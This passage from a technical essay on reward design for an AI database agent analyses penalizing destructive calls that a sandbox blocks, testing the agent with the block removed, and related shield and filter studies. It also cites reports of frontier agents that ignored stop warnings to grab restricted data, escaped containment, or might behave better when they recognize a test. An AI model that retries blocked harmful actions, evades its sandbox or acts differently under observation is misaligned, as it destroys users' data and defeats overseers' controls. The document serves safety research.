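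| The block stops one deletion, replay confirms it, and the agent repairs the code | 0 |
| The deletion gets through and the test passes | −1 |

If a repair succeeds 60% of the time and a block stops 95% of deletions, going straight to the repair has an expected reward of 0.6. Trying the deletion once first lowers this to about 0.43 if the trainer never replays blocked calls, and to about −0.43 if replay confirms every one as harmful. Using a command known to get past the block gives a reward of −1. If the judge wrongly flags 7% of safe calls, as TS-Guard did on AgentDojo, a ten-call repair loses 0.07 on average, which leaves an expected reward of 0.53.

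Because $C$ and $U$ rise with every call, an agent always has a reason to stop trying. The rising penalties could also produce very low scores, and a single episode at −20 can dominate an update. A cap would prevent this, but attempts beyond it would add no penalty, so it is better to end the episode after the third flagged call that replay hasn't cleared. At the same 7% error rate, about 3% of honest ten-call repairs would end early by mistake. The penalties still apply to an episode that stops early or runs out of room, which removes the loophole in the rubric's flat −0.5.

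The judge should read the request, the calls and their arguments. It should not see the agent's reasoning, for the reason OpenAI gives, or the sandbox's reply to a blocked call, which human raters should not see either. The trainer would need to check any extra deduction, such as one for length, against the amounts in the formula, because a length penalty of 1.93 would outweigh all of them.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the weights. In some tasks, the user should really want a table deleted, and $T$ should reward the deletion while $C$ does not count it. Otherwise the agent may learn to avoid deletion commands in general. In other tasks, the right answer is to decline, and the trainer has to leave out $D$ and set $T$ to reward the refusal. The share of benign tasks should be far larger than the 5% that Loye and colleagues used, since most database work is harmless.

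If every episode in a group deletes the table, each scores −1, and GRPO has no difference in scores to learn from. No choice of reward weights can fix this. The trainer can detect such groups and compare their scores with a running average from many other tasks, which makes the deletions less likely.

The values 0.1 and 0.5 are starting points, and the right values depend on how often the judge is wrong. A trainer with enough computing power to replay every flagged call can drop $U$ from the formula, because it is always zero.

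## Testing the trained agent with the block removed

Some customers will run the trained agent with a weaker block or none, so the trainer needs to know how often the agent would destroy their records. The training reward is a poor guide to this because the agent earned it with the block on.

### The test procedure

To run the test, the trainer fixes the model's parameters and gives it tasks that played no part in training. Most of them should offer a destructive shortcut, as the database test does. The rest should be ordinary repairs and legitimate deletions, as in the training mix. The trainer then takes three measurements:

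1. **The attempt rate with the block on.** The trainer measures this as a share of episodes, in a sandbox like the one the agent trained in.
2. **The harm rate with the block off.** The agent does the same tasks in a disposable copy that has no live connections and refuses nothing, and the trainer counts the episodes that end with production records missing.
3. **What the agent does after a first refusal.** It may go back to the repair, ask the user, or propose another harmful call.

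Until the block refuses a call, the agent reads the same text whether the block is on or off, so the attempt rate and the harm rate should be about equal. If the harm rate is higher, the attempt detector may be missing some attempts, or the agent may have found a tool in the copy that the training sandbox withheld. If the harm rate is lower, the detector is probably flagging harmless calls.

Two agents with the same attempt rate can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on what they do after a refusal. Suppose both propose the deletion in 5% of episodes, and a customer's block stops 95% of such calls. An agent that gives up after one refusal causes harm in 0.25% of episodes. If the other agent tries four more wordings, each with its own 5% chance of getting through, it causes harm in about 1.1%.

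A well-trained agent may attempt the deletion so rarely that the trainer has few blocked attempts to study. The trainer can start the episode from a prepared history in which the agent has already proposed the deletion and received a permission error. A model may react differently to a history it didn't write, so the trainer should report these episodes separately.

The trainer needs the same figures for the model before safety training, because a model that never deleted tables would pass even without the penalty. To compare two scoring rules, the trainer has to train two copies of the same model that differ only in the rule, then test both.

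### What a clean record proves

Suppose the agent makes no attempts in 300 independent runs. If its true attempt rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean record would be

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

This is just under 5%, so the trainer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For $n$ clean runs, the upper limit on the rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, or roughly $3/n$.

| Runs without an attempt | Upper limit on the attempt rate, at 95% confidence |
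|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even with a limit of 1%, an agent that meets 10,000 tempting tasks could delete up to 100 tables. A single attempt in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

The runs also have to be independent. If the trainer repeats one task 300 times, the result applies only to that task. If the trainer runs 30 tasks ten times each, and the agent's behavior depends almost entirely on the task, the evidence is closer to that from 30 independent runs than from 300. It is usually better to use compute for more tasks than for more repeats.

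Comparing two scoring rules takes far more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between attempt rates of 1% and 0.5% at the 5% significance level, the trainer needs about 4,700 runs of each agent. For rates of 10% and 5%, about 430 runs of each are enough. The trainer should therefore compare rules on tasks with strong temptations, where attempts are common, and treat the rates as valid only for tasks of that kind.

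No number of runs helps if the agent recognizes the test and behaves better because of it.

### Snakes that learned with and without a shield

The experiment closest to this test is in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where a learning agent plays a computer game, steering one of two snakes through a maze. The agent wins by eating all its apples before its rival does, or by cutting the rival off. At each junction, the shield calculates the chance that each available corridor leads to a collision within the next several steps, and it blocks corridors whose risk exceeds a threshold.

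The researchers trained four versions of one agent for 270,000 steps each, using Q-learning with a neural network. The agent gained 10 points for an apple and 100 for a win, and lost 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. These rewards encouraged it to take risks near the other snake. One version had no shield, so it crashed and lost games. Another had a strict shield (1% threshold) and received no feedback about blocked moves. The other two lost 100 points for every blocked move, one with the strict shield and one with a looser shield (50% threshold).

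Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with the strict one.

| Training | Average reward, shield off | Wins, shield off | Average reward, shield on | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78 | 870 | 96 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 39 | 698 | 93 | 906 |
| Strict shield and penalty | 60 | 776 | 98 | 919 |
| Loose shield and penalty | 45 | 741 | 97 | 925 |

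When tested with the shield on, the four agents perform about equally, with the two that received penalties slightly ahead. Those two were also ahead of the agent trained without a shield throughout training. When tested without the shield, the agent trained without one is clearly the best. A trainer who tested only with the shield on would have picked the wrong agent for a customer who has no shield.

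The two rows for the strict shield give the most direct evidence on the question about scoring. Both use the same shield, and penalizing blocked moves raised the agent's reward without the shield from 39 to 60, a little over half the way to the unshielded agent's 78. This supports penalizing the agent for blocked moves. But the table gives one figure for each kind of training, with no range across repeated training runs, so luck may explain some of the smaller gaps, such as the one between 60 and 45.

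The results were much the same for a more cautious agent on another map. This agent earned more for apples and nothing for cutting off its rival. The researchers paused training every 10,000 steps and had the agent play 1,000 games without a shield. The agent trained without a shield again had the fewest collisions. Of the three trained with shields, the one with a strict shield and penalties did noticeably better than the other two.

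### Why crashes taught the snakes more

Crashes in this game do no harm outside the simulation, so the snake trained without the shield could learn from thousands of them. The researchers tentatively suggest that the timing of the signal made the difference. A crash comes right after the move that caused it, but the shield penalizes moves that could lead to a crash some steps later, which may make it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

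The size of the penalty probably mattered too. If we count only the 100 points lost for a defeat, an unshielded snake loses 2 points on average when it makes a move with a 2% chance of a crash. The strict shield deducted 100 points for that move, the same as for a certain crash. The penalized agent could learn which moves the shield blocked, but not how dangerous they were. A shielded snake also spends less time in tight corners, so it gets less practice escaping them.

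The timing explanation doesn't easily account for one result. The loose shield allowed moves with a risk of up to 50%, so the snake trained with it had more chances to crash than the snake trained with the strict shield. Yet the snake trained with the loose shield did worse when the researchers removed the shields. Perhaps the loose shield blocked the moves most likely to end in a crash, which would have taught the snake most clearly what to avoid.

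The penalty in this experiment also differs from an attempt penalty, because the snake could choose only from the moves that the shield allowed and so never attempted a blocked one. Whenever the snake reached a junction with blocked moves, the learning algorithm applied a penalty of 100 to each blocked move. This is possible because Q-learning keeps a separate value for every move and a junction has only a few moves. Language-model training can't do the same for deletion commands that the model never wrote.

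The snake results therefore don't show how well an attempt penalty would work on the database agent, but they suggest that blocking every dangerous call is a poor way to teach it. The nearest equivalent of a crash is a deletion that runs in a disposable copy of the database, after which the agent gets no task reward.

### Drones that leaned on the filter

Research on controllers has compared penalizing and not penalizing corrected actions more directly. Krasowski and colleagues trained a simulated drone to hover in place, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. They tested replacing an unsafe action with a randomly chosen safe one and with the nearest safe one. In both cases, learning from the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the lowest intervention rate, the share of steps in which the safety check had to change the action.

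A constant penalty was enough. Training the agent as if it had chosen the safe substitute helped when the substitute was the nearest safe action, but hurt when the substitute was random. The penalized agents earned more reward than the average of the agents trained without a safety check, and those unchecked agents broke the safety limits.

The intervention rate is an attempt rate with the block on, so this experiment covers the first measurement in the test. *Safety Filtering While Training* covers both measurements. Its simulated drone had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds, earning up to 250 points for staying close to the path. The researchers set the position limits 5% inside the path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would exceed them. During training, a filter made the smallest change to the agent's action that kept the drone within the limits, and the researchers subtracted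 the square of that change, multiplied by a weight, from the agent's reward. They trained each version five times and tested it from 100 starting points.

| Training | Reward with the filter | Reward without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 for each violation | 210 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
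| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a weight of 1, the drone earned the highest reward with the filter on but could barely fly the course without it. It probably learned to rely on the filter to turn poor commands into usable ones, since small corrections were penalized only lightly. A weight of 10 removed this dependence on average, though results varied widely between runs. A weight of 100 made the results more consistent but lowered the reward with the filter on by about 5%.

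A trainer who tuned the penalty for attempted harmful actions by performance with the block on would choose a penalty of 1 and get one of the two agents that fail worst with the block off. For the database agent, the trainer should therefore choose this penalty from results with the block off.

These rewards measure only how well the drone followed the path. Every version broke the limits when the researchers removed the filter, although larger penalties led to fewer violations. Larger penalties also made the drone fly more smoothly with the filter on, because it pushed against the limits less often. The paper advises keeping the filter on even after training with penalties, much as *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* does.

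The first two rows show the opposite problem. Drones trained without the filter lost reward when the researchers added it, and the version without a penalty lost 22 points. A customer's block could also disrupt a database agent that has only worked without one, so the trainer should measure both task success and harm, with and without the block.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) gives a proof that using a filter in training need not limit the final controller's performance. The drone's results with the filter on fit this claim. But the proof concerns controllers that keep their filter, and the paper cites earlier studies in which controllers unaware of a filter kept attempting unsafe actions.

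### Restoring the actions that training withheld

The sandbox can also withhold an action altogether, and one experiment shows what happens when the action later becomes available again. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) uses a small strategy game where an agent directs a worker to harvest resources. At each step the agent picks a square on the map, and the choice is valid only if the square holds a unit the agent controls. Most choices are therefore invalid, and the game ignores them, so the experiment concerns wasted moves rather than harmful ones.

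Some agents trained with a mask, which reduces the probability of choosing an invalid square almost to zero. Others could choose any square and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 from their reward for each invalid choice. The researchers trained each type of agent for 500,000 steps with four random seeds and counted a score of 40 as solving the task.

| Map size | Best agent trained with penalties | Masked agent, mask on | Masked agent, mask removed | Invalid squares picked per game, mask removed |
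|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40 | 40 | 34 | 64 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.5 | 40 | 26 | 129 |
| 16 × 16 | 1 | 40 | 17 | 165 |
| 24 × 24 | 0.5 | 40 | 17 | 150 |

A game lasts at most 200 steps, so on the 16 × 16 map more than four in five of the masked agent's choices were invalid once the mask was removed. The mask had blocked such choices during training, and without it the agent had little sense of which squares to pick. This supports the concern that an agent gets no practice at leaving alone a tool withheld during training.

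When invalid choices were refused without a penalty, agents made about 185 and 198 of them per game on the two largest maps. A penalty of 0.01 cut this nearly to zero, but on every map except the smallest, those agents hardly harvested anything. With a penalty of 1, agents on the smallest map made no invalid choices but also scored nothing, so they would look perfect if judged only by attempt rate.

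Penalties probably failed on large maps because an untrained agent picks squares at random and almost never finds a valid one. A language model can make valid calls from the start, so its training shouldn't collapse in the same way. The masked agent is the more useful warning, because its flaws showed only after the researchers removed the mask.

### Why attempts can continue

Even a large penalty may not bring the attempt rate to zero. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained agents on three Atari games and defined a catastrophe for each: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

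For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and blocked catastrophic moves. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, on the person's decisions, and it blocked moves for the rest of training. The agent lost reward for each blocked move. A comparison agent started under the same human supervision, then continued with the penalty but no blocking. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything an agent could earn in an episode, so causing a catastrophe could never increase its total reward.

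Agents with no oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The penalty alone kept the total low, but in all three games the agents continued to cause catastrophes at a rate that didn't appear to be falling to zero. Adding the block brought the total to zero in Pong and Space Invaders. Agents trained with both also improved faster and earned more reward than those with the penalty alone.

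The blocked Pong agent still attempted a catastrophic move about once in 100 episodes after it had mastered the game. Saunders and colleagues considered two explanations. One was that the agent draws its moves at random from a set of probabilities, so it sometimes makes an unlikely move. The other was that later learning updates overwrite what the agent learned about the penalty. They separated the two by turning off learning and by making the agent always take its most probable move.

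| How the agent picks a move | Attempts per episode, learning on | Attempts per episode, learning off |
|---|---|---|
| Draws from its probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Takes the most probable move | 0.079 | 0 |

The rate fell only when learning stopped, which suggests that forgetting was the main cause. Once the agent avoids the bottom of the screen, it stops receiving the penalty, and updates made for other reasons gradually change how it evaluates that area. It then tries the move again and relearns to avoid it. In an agent that had already mastered the game, the probability of a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 0.3.

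The database agent's attempt rate may depend on when training stops, so the trainer should repeat the test after any further training, even on unrelated skills. The trainer should also keep tempting tasks in the training mix to the end. Language models learn differently from small Atari networks, so the effect may not be the same size.

An agent that attempts a catastrophe in 0.3% of episodes has a 41% chance of completing 300 episodes without attempting one, so a clean record over that many episodes may be weak evidence that the agent is safe.

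Saunders and colleagues use the number of blocked attempts to measure how many catastrophes would have happened with the block off. This works only if the detector recognizes every attempt, and in Road Runner it missed some. The reward favored the catastrophe, because dying at the right moment on the first level made the player repeat part of it, which earned the agent more points than moving on.

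An early version of the Blocker worked well for 16 million frames. The agent then encountered situations unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. The agent wasn't penalized for these deaths because the Blocker didn't flag them. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels of 20,000 training frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the rate from 0.002 deaths per frame to 0.0001, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

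An attempt rate based on the Blocker's own flags would have looked fine while the agent was dying. The death count came from the game itself, and the database trainer can similarly check for missing records. The trainer should also test the block separately from the agent. Saunders and colleagues tested their Pong Blocker with several other agents, including one they had previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe, and the Blocker stopped every attempt.

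Testing the detector gets harder as the agent improves. Early in training, about one Pong frame in 166 was a catastrophe that the person had to block, but later only about one in 100,000 was. At 0.8 seconds per frame, a person needs about four hours to collect 120 examples at the early rate and about 110 days at the later one. The database trainer should therefore save the harmful calls from the start of training and use them to check the detector at the end.

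### Frontier agents in 2026

The experiments above use small networks in games and simulated flight. Evidence about the most capable language-model agents comes mainly from incidents and security tests. The security lab Irregular deliberately tested capable models with few safeguards, and Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* reports that agents told not to take a restricted action still obtained the restricted data in 107 of 120 runs.

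The summer's break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are weaker evidence about persistence, since they chiefly showed that containment can fail.

None of this isolates the effect of the scoring rule. An incident can't show what the same model would have done if training had scored blocked calls differently, and Irregular's agents differ from one another in size, training data and safeguards. The results still help with designing the test. If capable agents often carry on after a warning, a test that ends at the first refusal will miss much of the harm, so the trainer should let those episodes run to full length.
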